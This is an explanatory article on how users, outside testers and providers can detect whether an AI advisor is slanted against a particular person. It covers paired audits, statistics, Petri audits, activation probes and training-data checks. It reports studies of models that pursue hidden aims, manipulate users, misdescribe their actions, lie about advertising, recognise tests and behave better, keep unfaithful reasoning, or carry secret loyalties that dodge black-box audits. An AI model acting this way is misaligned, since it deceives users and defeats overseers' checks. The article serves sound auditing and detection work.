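A false disclosure could be worse than none, because a user who believes her advisor is neutral has less reason to check it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Asking the advisor is not a reliable substitute. One participant in Tang and colleagues' experiment asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and complained afterwards that it had said no.

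### What a user can do alone

Maya can take some precautions without help from the provider. The evidence that they work is limited, and some of it comes from experiments designed to test something else.

Maya could write down her view of Tom before asking about him, including a rating, her reasons and what would change her mind. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did something similar, and many changed their rankings even though they could see their original answers. So writing down an opinion doesn't reliably protect it. It might still weaken the influence, but the experiment couldn't test this because everyone recorded a ranking first. If the record shows that Maya's rating of Tom has dropped from 70 to 55 in two months, she can also look for events that justify the drop instead of assuming she always felt this way. She would have to write the record before reading the morning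 summary, and it wouldn't show why her opinion had changed.

Reading Tom's original messages is the most direct check on a summary, because it can reveal what the advisor left out. None of these experiments tested this check, and access to the originals may not be enough, since the analysts who used the slanted coding agent also had the original data. Maya should probably read the messages before the summary, so that the advisor's wording doesn't shape how she reads them.

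She doesn't have to read everything. If the advisor distorts a share *p* of Tom's messages and she checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one distortion = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one message in five is distorted, checking ten gives her an 89% chance of finding at least one. If one in twenty is distorted, the chance is 40%, and she would need to check about 45 messages to reach 90%. These figures assume she recognises a distortion when she sees one. A single bad summary could also be an ordinary mistake, so she should check some of another colleague's messages for comparison.

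Maya could also ask the advisor for Tom's side of the story. Smith and colleagues found that after DISARM exposed the manipulative AI, 5.5% of people's messages to it asked for a balanced or alternative view. They grouped these requests with three other ways of redirecting the AI, such as demanding specifics. People who did more of this moved slightly less towards the AI's aim, but the link disappeared in a second analysis. Participants also chose how to respond, so those who redirected the AI more may have been more sceptical to begin with.

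There is stronger evidence for a related request. When users asked for a neutral comparison table, models almost stopped recommending sponsored flights. But that test measured the models' recommendations, not people's beliefs. A slanted advisor might also write a weak defence of Tom. Maya could make this harder by asking for specific items, such as every message in which he apologised, explained a delay or delivered early, with dates she can check.

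Finally, she could put the same question to an assistant from another company. None of these experiments tested whether this protects users. It should work best against a slant specific to her advisor, such as a planted memory or an instruction from her employer. It would work less well against sycophancy, because the second assistant may also take her side, so she should describe the dispute without revealing which person she is. She should also give it Tom's original messages, because her advisor's summary may leave things out. If the two assistants disagree, she still won't know which one is slanted, but she will know which messages to reread. Tom might reasonably object to her sending his words to another company.

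## How can an outsider test whether an advisor is slanted against someone?

Maya can check some of her advisor's summaries against Tom's messages, but she can't see what it would have written if another colleague had sent them. A researcher, journalist or consumer group can test this by using ordinary accounts to give an advisor hundreds of invented message threads, changing who sent them, and comparing the results. This black-box audit needs no help from the provider. It measures what the advisor writes, but doesn't measure how that affects anyone's beliefs.

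### Changing only the sender

A paired test of Maya's advisor could work like this:

1. The tester writes 200 message threads of the kind colleagues exchange, including missed deadlines, apologies, thanks and jokes that might be digs.
2. The tester makes two versions of each thread. They are identical except that Tom sends one and a colleague called Daniel sends the other.
3. The advisor receives each version in a separate conversation. It writes a summary and a draft reply, and answers a question such as whether Maya can rely on the sender for Thursday.
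4. The tester replaces the names in the outputs with "the sender" and shuffles them. Raters who don't know which version they are reading score each output for warmth towards the sender, from 1 (hostile) to 7 (very warm).
5. For each thread, the tester subtracts Daniel's score from Tom's, then averages the 200 differences.

A test can detect only the effects of what the tester changes. In a new account, "Tom" is only a name, so the test measures how the advisor reacts to the name and anything it suggests, such as gender or age. If the advisor has saved unkind notes about the real Tom, their effect will appear only in an account that contains those notes.

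The tester also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing important has changed, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI emergency triage, changes the patient's gender in some pairs, but in others, as a control, it only swaps the name for another from the same gender and ethnic group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. Here, the tester could compare Daniel with a third colleague, Mark. If the gap between Daniel and Mark is as large as the gap between Tom and Daniel, there is little sign of a slant against Tom.

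Repeating each test also reduces the effect of chance. For its audit of Apple's summaries, AI Forensics wrote four versions of each of its 200 stories and had the model summarise each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries, according to The Decoder. AI Forensics also tested a Google model a third the size of Apple's on its ambiguous social scenarios. The Google model invented associations in 6% of cases, less than half as often as Apple's, so the small size of Apple's model doesn't explain its higher rate.

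Refusals can also be evidence of slant. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), another audit of Apple's on-device model, found that it refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while the other small models refused none. If Maya's advisor refused Tom's messages more often than Daniel's, a tester who discarded the refusals would miss the difference.

### When is a difference more than chance?

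Suppose that the outputs about Tom score 0.30 points lower on average than those about Daniel, and that the 200 differences have an SD of 1.5 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if the tester repeated the test with new threads, is

standard error = 1.5 / √200 = 0.106.

The average is therefore 0.30 / 0.106 = 2.83 standard errors below zero. If the advisor treated the two men alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests (*p* ≈ 0.005). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to −0.09, so the slant is probably real but could be very small.

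Pairing makes the test more sensitive. Some threads sound friendlier than others whoever sends them, and comparing each thread with its twin removes that variation. But the calculation assumes that the 200 threads are independent. Twenty threads reworded ten times each would provide much less information.

If the tester suspected a slant against Tom from the start, a *p*-value of 0.005 is fairly strong evidence. It is weaker if the tester checked 20 colleagues and Tom's result stood out. Even if the advisor treated everyone alike, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 is

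1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Tom's result fails. This doesn't clear the advisor, because 200 pairs may be too few. To have an 80% chance of meeting the stricter threshold when the true difference is 0.30 points, the tester needs

*n* ≈ (3.02 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.30)² ≈ 370 pairs.

Here 3.02 is the number of standard errors for a threshold of 0.0025, and 0.84 is the number for the 80% chance. Testing all 20 colleagues this thoroughly would take about 7,400 pairs.

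The tester could reduce the amount of testing by using the first round only to identify possible targets, then testing only for a slant against Tom, with new threads and the ordinary threshold. About 200 new pairs would be enough if the true difference were 0.30 points. However, the difference is probably smaller, because the tester picked Tom for his unusually low score, which was probably partly due to chance.

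Many researchers use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. With 20 tests, it compares the lowest *p*-value with 0.0025, the next lowest with 0.005, the next with 0.0075, and so on. Tom's result would pass if two other colleagues had lower *p*-values.

### Paired tests of quarrels

The closest existing tests change the gender of the people in a quarrel. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of genders for the poster and the other person. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then judged whether the poster was at fault.

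Changing one person's gender changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured the woman and 1,326 went the other way, out of 45,065 comparisons. The net effect was

(3,502 − 1,326) / 45,065 = 4.8%.

The net effect is more informative than the total number of changes, because some verdicts change at random. When the researchers gave a model the same post five times, up to 10% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. Random changes should favour men and women about equally, so they mostly cancel out.

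The other person's gender mattered more than the poster's. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that a model blamed the poster by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. These figures make the effect sound larger than it was, because the models blamed only 4% to 25% of posters to begin with. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

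An advisor might therefore excuse Maya for snapping at Tom but criticise her for saying the same thing to a woman called Tina. A test that changed only Maya's gender would miss most of this bias.

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,298 descriptions of bad behaviour, each told once by a man and once by a woman. In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4, for example, did so for 90% of the men and 68% of the women. The gap was about 6 points in public conflicts, such as those over taking credit for a colleague's work.

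However, the prompts about partners changed the partner's gender along with the narrator's. The man had always wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend, so some of the gap may reflect the gender of the person harmed. The result from Sharma and colleagues makes this more likely. The prompts about public conflicts changed only the narrator's gender, which may partly explain their smaller gap.

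Si and colleagues also used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to score the replies. It could probably tell the narrator's gender from phrases such as "your girlfriend", so its own bias may have affected the scores. The tester should therefore hide the names from any person or AI model that rates the outputs about Tom.

### Accounts with a history

Both studies gave the models a description of a conflict, without months of earlier conversations. Maya's advisor has that history, and a test on an empty account could miss a slant that depends on it.

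*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used people's real chat histories to generate new advice about their personal lives. Advice that drew on a memory profile of the user was more sycophantic than advice from a fresh conversation, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. These models are now old, but the differences between them suggest that testers should check each advisor rather than assume that memory always makes it more agreeable.

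Testing with the product's own memory is better than pasting old chats into a new conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. That step might, for example, keep Maya's complaint about Tom but drop the advisor's reply that finance had caused the delay.

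*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares memory systems with using no memory and with using the full record. The same comparison would help a tester find the source of a slant against Tom. If the slant appears only when the advisor uses its saved notes, the notes are probably the source.

Some effects of memory on an advisor's answers are legitimate. *PersistBench* (2026) counts memory-induced sycophancy only when the right answer should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs, as with the question of whether Tom sent the figures on Thursday. Maya's past frustration is relevant to whether she would enjoy another project with him, so an advisor can consider it when answering that question.

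To test whether a user's past complaints leave an advisor slanted against someone, the tester could create two accounts with the same eight weeks of invented messages and chats, in which Tom and Daniel perform equally well. The only difference would be that the user complains about Tom in one account and makes the same complaints about Daniel in the other. Both accounts would then receive the same new thread from Tom. If the advisor described Tom more coldly in the account with complaints about him, those complaints would be the likely cause. The two men need to perform equally well because an advisor that remembers real missed deadlines has a good reason to be cautious.

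Twin accounts create some practical problems:

- **Memory changes during the test.** By the fiftieth thread, the advisor may have saved notes about the other 49. The tester has to restore the account each time or, if the product doesn't allow this, vary the order of the threads and use more accounts.
- **The provider may update the model.** Both accounts should receive each thread at about the same time, so that an update doesn't look like a slant.
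- **One pair of accounts represents one history.** Two hundred threads can show that this particular history produces a slant, but not how common the slant is among users. For that, the tester needs many pairs of accounts with different histories.

The tester should also vary the length of the conversation, for example by asking the same question about Tom at the start of some conversations and near the end of others. An advisor might be fair when Maya first asks about him but side with her after 20 messages of complaint.

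### Opposing sides in politics

Researchers have used a similar approach to test whether AI models treat opposing political sides equally. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published one of the most detailed attempts in May. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, matched 50 left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each topic was, using five wordings:

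50 pairs × 4 judgements × 5 wordings = 1,000 paired questions.

An AI judge then produced two scores. For *sentiment consistency*, it compared the framing of the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly, or blaming one side's failures on character but the other's on circumstances. For *helpfulness consistency*, it rated how directly and fully each answer addressed the question.

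Using both scores makes each one harder to game. A model that hedges every answer treats the two sides alike but is useless, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks for is helpful but can be manipulative on behalf of either side.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
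| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered more limited criticisms instead. Newer models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5 averaged 64.7% across the two scores, while GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2%. The table shows results from the spring, and companies have released newer models since.

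The last two rows show the effect of training. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, they rewarded it for direct, helpful answers about topics on either side. On the other half, a judge compared its answer with deliberately left-leaning and right-leaning ones and rewarded it for landing in the middle. After training, the model outscored every other model in the table on both measures. Its score on a separate even-handedness test published by Anthropic also rose from 82% to 98%. But its sentiment score was still only 61.5%, so plenty of its framing was still uneven.

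Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the guidance on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, and the average barely changed.

The scores depend partly on which model is the judge. The trained model's sentiment score was 61.5% with GPT-5.5, the judge used for the table, but 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Phan and colleagues compared the trained model with six leading models under four judges, and it had the highest average under all four. Among the six leading models, however, GPT-5.5 ranked first only when it was also the judge.

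A more basic problem is that the two sides of a pair differ in more than their politics. Obama and Reagan did different things, so fair answers about them may differ too. A paired test of Tom avoids this because the messages are identical. The sentiment score also measures how unevenly a model treats the two sides but not which side it favours, which Maya would also want to know.

The list of techniques could still be useful to someone rating summaries of Tom's messages. One technique is to use "but" or "although" to undercut whatever comes before it. "Tom sent the figures, but they were late" and "The figures were late, but Tom sent them" contain the same facts, but the second makes him look better. A rater who only checked for errors would rate them the same.

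### Automated conversations

Most of the political test consisted of single questions and answers, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Automated audits can examine longer exchanges by having one AI model play the user. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

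Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results on 181 scenarios, with judges from three companies. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users. Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did, often by taking actions nobody asked for and then misdescribing them. These results date from January, and all three models now have successors.

Petri's standard scores do not measure whether a model is slanted against a particular person. To test for this, a tester could write a scenario in which the auditor plays Maya, complains about Tom, and then asks for advice about him. The tester would then have to run the scenario again with Daniel in Tom's place. The auditor may say different things in the two conversations, which could also change the advice, so the tester would need either to do more runs or to reuse the same user messages in both versions.

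Petri conversations are also short compared with how long someone would use a personal advisor. For example, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limits the auditor to 30 turns per audit.

Many models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But they also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, which can make a model look better behaved.

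Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, with an add-on that tests a model with its real standing instructions and the software around it. This should help with a product such as Maya's advisor, whose behaviour depends on both, although an outsider may not have access to either. Anthropic has also handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people will see its results as neutral.

Small choices in the set-up can change the outcome of an automated audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether giving a Petri auditor extra material would help it elicit more of the target behaviour. A codebase sometimes reduced the amount it elicited, and transcripts of the model's past behaviour had no convincing benefit. An audit that finds no slant under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that an advisor is fair.

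*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for manipulation by putting them through 1,000 four-turn conversations about matters such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. Each model had a hidden instruction that set its main objective, and GPT-4o played the user. A judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum of 150 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged over 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as capable as those models.

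Flat denial of facts never occurred in the 13,000 conversations. The models more often flattered the user or hid their objective.

The more manipulation the judge reported, the less the simulated user resisted (a correlation of −0.89). However, versions of GPT-4o both simulated the user and judged the conversations, so this result may reveal more about GPT-4o than about people. Yue and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably with its instructions. Testing only the underlying model may therefore mislead testers about a product that adds its own instructions.

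An older test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with summaries. It contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including "sneaking", which is changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. Across 14 models, sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations, more than any other kind, while sycophancy appeared in 13%.

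These figures don't describe today's assistants, because all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and the prompts were deliberately provocative. Kran and colleagues also could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products. The "sneaking" category is still useful, because it could cover a summary that turns "waiting for finance" into "late again". But to learn whether that change is a slant against Tom, the tester would have to check whether the assistant makes such changes less often for Daniel.

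### Slants that appear rarely

All these tests examine a sample of situations, so they can miss a slant that appears in only a few. Suppose that an advisor turns against Tom in one context per 1,000, perhaps only when he asks for a favour on a day when Maya has complained about her workload. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss that context is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A tester would need about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of seeing no slanted summary to 5%. Even then, the tester might not recognise the slant, because one cold summary among thousands looks like ordinary variation and would hardly affect the average. The tester could repeat the tests that produced the coldest summaries many times under both names to see whether the difference returns.

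A good test should include many versions of the decisions that matter most, even if they make up a tiny share of ordinary use. Maya's manager might ask her about the next project only once a year, but Tom's place on it could depend on the advice she gets that day.

Someone who plants a slant can also deliberately make it rare. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that black-box audits almost always missed a narrow secret loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served. Inspecting the training data worked better.

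Maya's suspicions could therefore save a tester a lot of work. If she reports that the advice seems slanted against Tom whenever she asks about the next project, the tester can focus on that question instead of spreading 1,000 tests across everything her advisor does.

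## What can conversation records, reasoning and model internals reveal?

Someone with access to Maya's records can compare Tom's real messages with the summaries her advisor wrote from them, whereas an outside tester has to invent the messages. The provider can also examine the model's internal activity and training data, and may have the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. These sources can show where a slant came from, which is hard to tell from the advice alone. But most tools for searching them look for lies or manipulative language, and a summary that leaves out an apology may contain neither.

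### Conversations with a hidden aim

The records in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) are unusually useful because the researchers knew both the AI's aim and how each user's belief changed. The 1,035 participants, in the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. People who asked about loneliness, for example, rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

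The hidden aims concerned dependence on the AI, productivity at the expense of well-being, personal data, sales, and beliefs about public issues. Each aim had a harmful and a beneficial version. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI with a harmful aim, a beneficial aim, or no hidden aim. They also gave some of the AIs information about the participant's personality and values.

Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. That average includes conversations in which the AI had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of hidden aims. The median change was near zero when direction was taken into account. A harmful aim doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief (an odds ratio of 2.01), which is better evidence of influence. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average movement.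 Both studies measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply existing tests for manipulation and deception to all 1,035 conversations. They measured how closely the results correlated with the size of each person's belief shift. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the test measured | Correlation with size of belief shift |
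|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Lying (the AI-LieDar test) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (the CLAIM test) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (the MentalManip test) | −0.022 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation with belief change, and it was weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in belief change between people (squared correlation = 0.019).

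The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because an honest conversation can change someone's mind a great deal and a good manipulation detector shouldn't flag it. Shen and colleagues accept that the detectors may do their intended job well, but argue that a provider can't use them to find the conversations that changed people's beliefs.

The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, but this was only slightly better than the error of about 15.7 points that would have resulted from predicting no change for anyone. Adding people's profiles did not consistently help. A provider might use such predictions to decide which conversations to examine first, but they are much too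 rough to establish that Maya's advisor lowered her opinion of Tom by ten points.

### Manipulative wording and changed beliefs

A much larger study found a similar gap between what an AI writes and its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. In one version, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had only the goal.

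In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the AI had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated money. Results on the other topics were more mixed. With investments, for example, more people strengthened their existing beliefs when the AI had been told to manipulate them, but not significantly more reversed their beliefs.

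Some tactics may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging other people was associated with more. The second result is worrying for Tom, but these are only correlations from political discussions. For example, an AI may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Suppose Maya's advisor warns her that she will regret trusting Tom, and she dismisses the warning. The next day it lists four deadlines he missed but leaves out six he met, and she changes her mind. A detector that looks for fear appeals would flag the first conversation but miss the second. To find the omission, an investigator has to compare the advisor's answer with Tom's original messages.

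Records are most useful for detecting selective omission. An investigator could count how many apologies from Tom and from each of Maya's other colleagues the advisor included in its summaries for her. If it included 3 of Tom's 20 apologies but 12 of Daniel's 20, that would be a reason to look further. The apologies might differ in importance, so the next step would be to run Tom's messages through the advisor again under Daniel's name. That would require the same version of the model, with the instructions and saved notes it had at the time.

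Even complete records of the advice would not show what Maya thought of Tom unless she had told the advisor. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations had the same limitation, since transcripts seldom show what users came to believe.

### Why most alarms could be false

A provider can't have people compare every summary with the original messages, so it would need an automatic detector. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if slanted conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is slanted, and that a detector catches 90% of slanted conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations:

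- 100 are slanted, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not slanted, and the detector flags 999 of them.

The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 1,100. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are slanted,

share of alarms that are correct = (catch rate × π) / (catch rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)).

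*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) used this formula to assess how well AI models detect what the paper calls hidden intentions. It defines ten categories: strategic vagueness, unjustified authority, excessive caution, false consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, telling users what they already believe, emotional manipulation, and disinformation or bias. A small check of publicly available models found examples of all ten.

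To measure how well hidden intentions can be detected, the researchers had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with instructions that produced a hidden intention in a known half of the replies. Other models then judged the replies. In the easier test, the judge knew which category of hidden intention to look for, while in the harder test it had to decide whether a reply contained any hidden intention. The last column below shows the formula's result for the harder test, assuming that one reply in 1,000 has a hidden intention.

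| Judge | Category known: missed / wrongly flagged | Category unknown: missed / wrongly flagged | Correct alarms at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 20% / 19% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 27% / 10% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 52% / 3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | 2% / 66% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4 caught almost every real case in the harder test because it flagged most replies, including two-thirds of the innocent ones. OpenAI's o3 raised few false alarms but missed half the real cases. Judges did better when given the definitions of all ten categories, but still worse than when they knew which category to look for. GPT-5.4, the newest judge, was not clearly better than GPT-4.1.

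Srivastav and colleagues regard this as a best case, because the hidden intentions were obvious and each appeared in a single reply. The judges had no original messages to compare the replies with, so they could not have noticed a missing apology.

Nobody knows how common slanted advice is, and the rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Alarms become much more reliable when a specific complaint narrows the search. If one in ten of Maya's conversations about the next project is slanted, and the detector catches 90% of the slanted conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 91% of its alarms will be correct.

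### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If Maya's employer had instructed her advisor to favour her manager, that instruction might appear in the reasoning. This would be much stronger evidence than a cold summary of Tom's messages. Users may see only a condensed version of the reasoning, so the provider is usually better able to check.

One test of such reasoning, FACE-Eval, comes close to Maya's situation. In this test, described in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a model helps a user with a decision after receiving information about the user's preference. The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. The researchers check whether the model's answer moves towards the preference,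 and whether a second model can tell this from the reasoning alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning does not always show that it adapted its answer to the user. The researchers do not treat these omissions as deliberate concealment, and they note that adapting can be appropriate, as when a model gives an expert a more technical answer. Training models to mention such influences might not solve the problem, because they could learn to add a stock phrase instead of accurately explaining what affected the answer.

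*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) also found that written reasoning can be an unreliable guide when a detail in the context sways a model that hasn't been told to hide the influence. A saved note that Maya finds Tom unreliable could be such a detail. The advisor might judge him more harshly because of the note while its reasoning discussed only his deadlines. If the reasoning mentions the note, an investigator has good reason to look further, but the note could have influenced the advisor even if the reasoning never mentions it.

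### Probes of a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is a lie. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

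*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and probability = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to recognise persuasion from a model's activations, using about 100 AI-written conversations of each type. They then tested the probes on conversations in which one person had asked another to donate to charity. The probes' accuracy at detecting whether the attempt had succeeded peaked around the middle of the conversation, when people usually announced their decision. The probes also made mistakes. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose after a refusal because the person ended with a friendly goodbye. Attempts to read people's personalities from the activations had mixed results.

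The model with the probes, Llama 3.2 3B, took no part in these conversations and only processed the text afterwards. The probes therefore detected signs of persuasion in what people wrote, which is different from detecting an advisor's own aim.

Activations sometimes contain information that the text lacks. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy with detectors that used only the text. The probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate for one Llama model, but probes gave little or no advantage for some of the other models. A method that works on one company's advisor may therefore add nothing on another's.

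The most impressive results concern lies about hidden aims. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One model steered business customers who asked about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, an invented company, but behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, so that some denials were lies and others were honest.

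For five of the eight models, the probes gave a random lie a higher score than a random honest denial at least 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the Bird Labs model served a business customer, the probes caught 94% of its lies and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials. On the free plan, they flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-plan role. An investigator should therefore question Maya's advisor in her own account, with its usual instructions and memory.

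Some models developed in China give false answers to politically sensitive questions, a problem that no one set up for the experiment. For all but the smallest model tested, probes also separated these false answers from truthful ones at least 98% of the time, by the same measure. Probes could therefore help when an investigator has no trustworthy second model to check the facts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that the model treats as false, and explicitly excluded misleading statements that are true. The probes would therefore not flag "Tom is late with the figures again". An investigator could instead ask the advisor whether it had left out anything in Tom's favour, and probe the answer. If it had deliberately dropped the apology, "no" would be a lie. No experiment has tested this method on summaries. It would probably miss an accidental slant, because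 the advisor might have no internal sign of having done anything wrong.

False alarms are a problem here too. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, and a probe caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, only about 4.5% of the denials it flagged would be lies. But probes need little extra computation, because they use numbers the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as a central reason for using them instead of having another language model read all the text. A provider could run a probe on every answer and use slower checks only on the answers the probe flags.

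### Training data

Searching the training data has exposed secret loyalties that outside tests missed. But an accidental slant has no planted examples to find, so investigators have to look for a tendency spread across many ordinary examples.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such a tendency in three collections of human ratings, of the kind that companies use to train models. In each collection, people had compared replies and chosen the one they preferred. The researchers, at Meta, used an AI grader to score how far each reply agreed with the user. They then calculated

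margin = share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more − share in which it agreed less.

In HH-RLHF, a collection published by Anthropic, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In many of these cases the user was right, so it was reasonable to prefer the reply that agreed more.

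The more worrying cases were claims about morality or other people that the grader judged to be wrong. For these, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. If Maya insisted that one late reply proved Tom despised her, a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes might learn to agree. This part of the study examined only the ratings, so it does not show that any model learned to do this. The results suggest that an auditor should check quarrels and personal judgements separately, because an overall average could hide the problem.

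Training data also can't reveal a slant that comes from the user's own history. In another part of the study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed an invented user's profile directly before that user's question. Across 14 models, adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, even though the models themselves were unchanged. An investigator who had all the training data but not Maya's saved notes could miss the reason her advisor agreed with her about Tom.

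### Records on the phone or on the provider's servers

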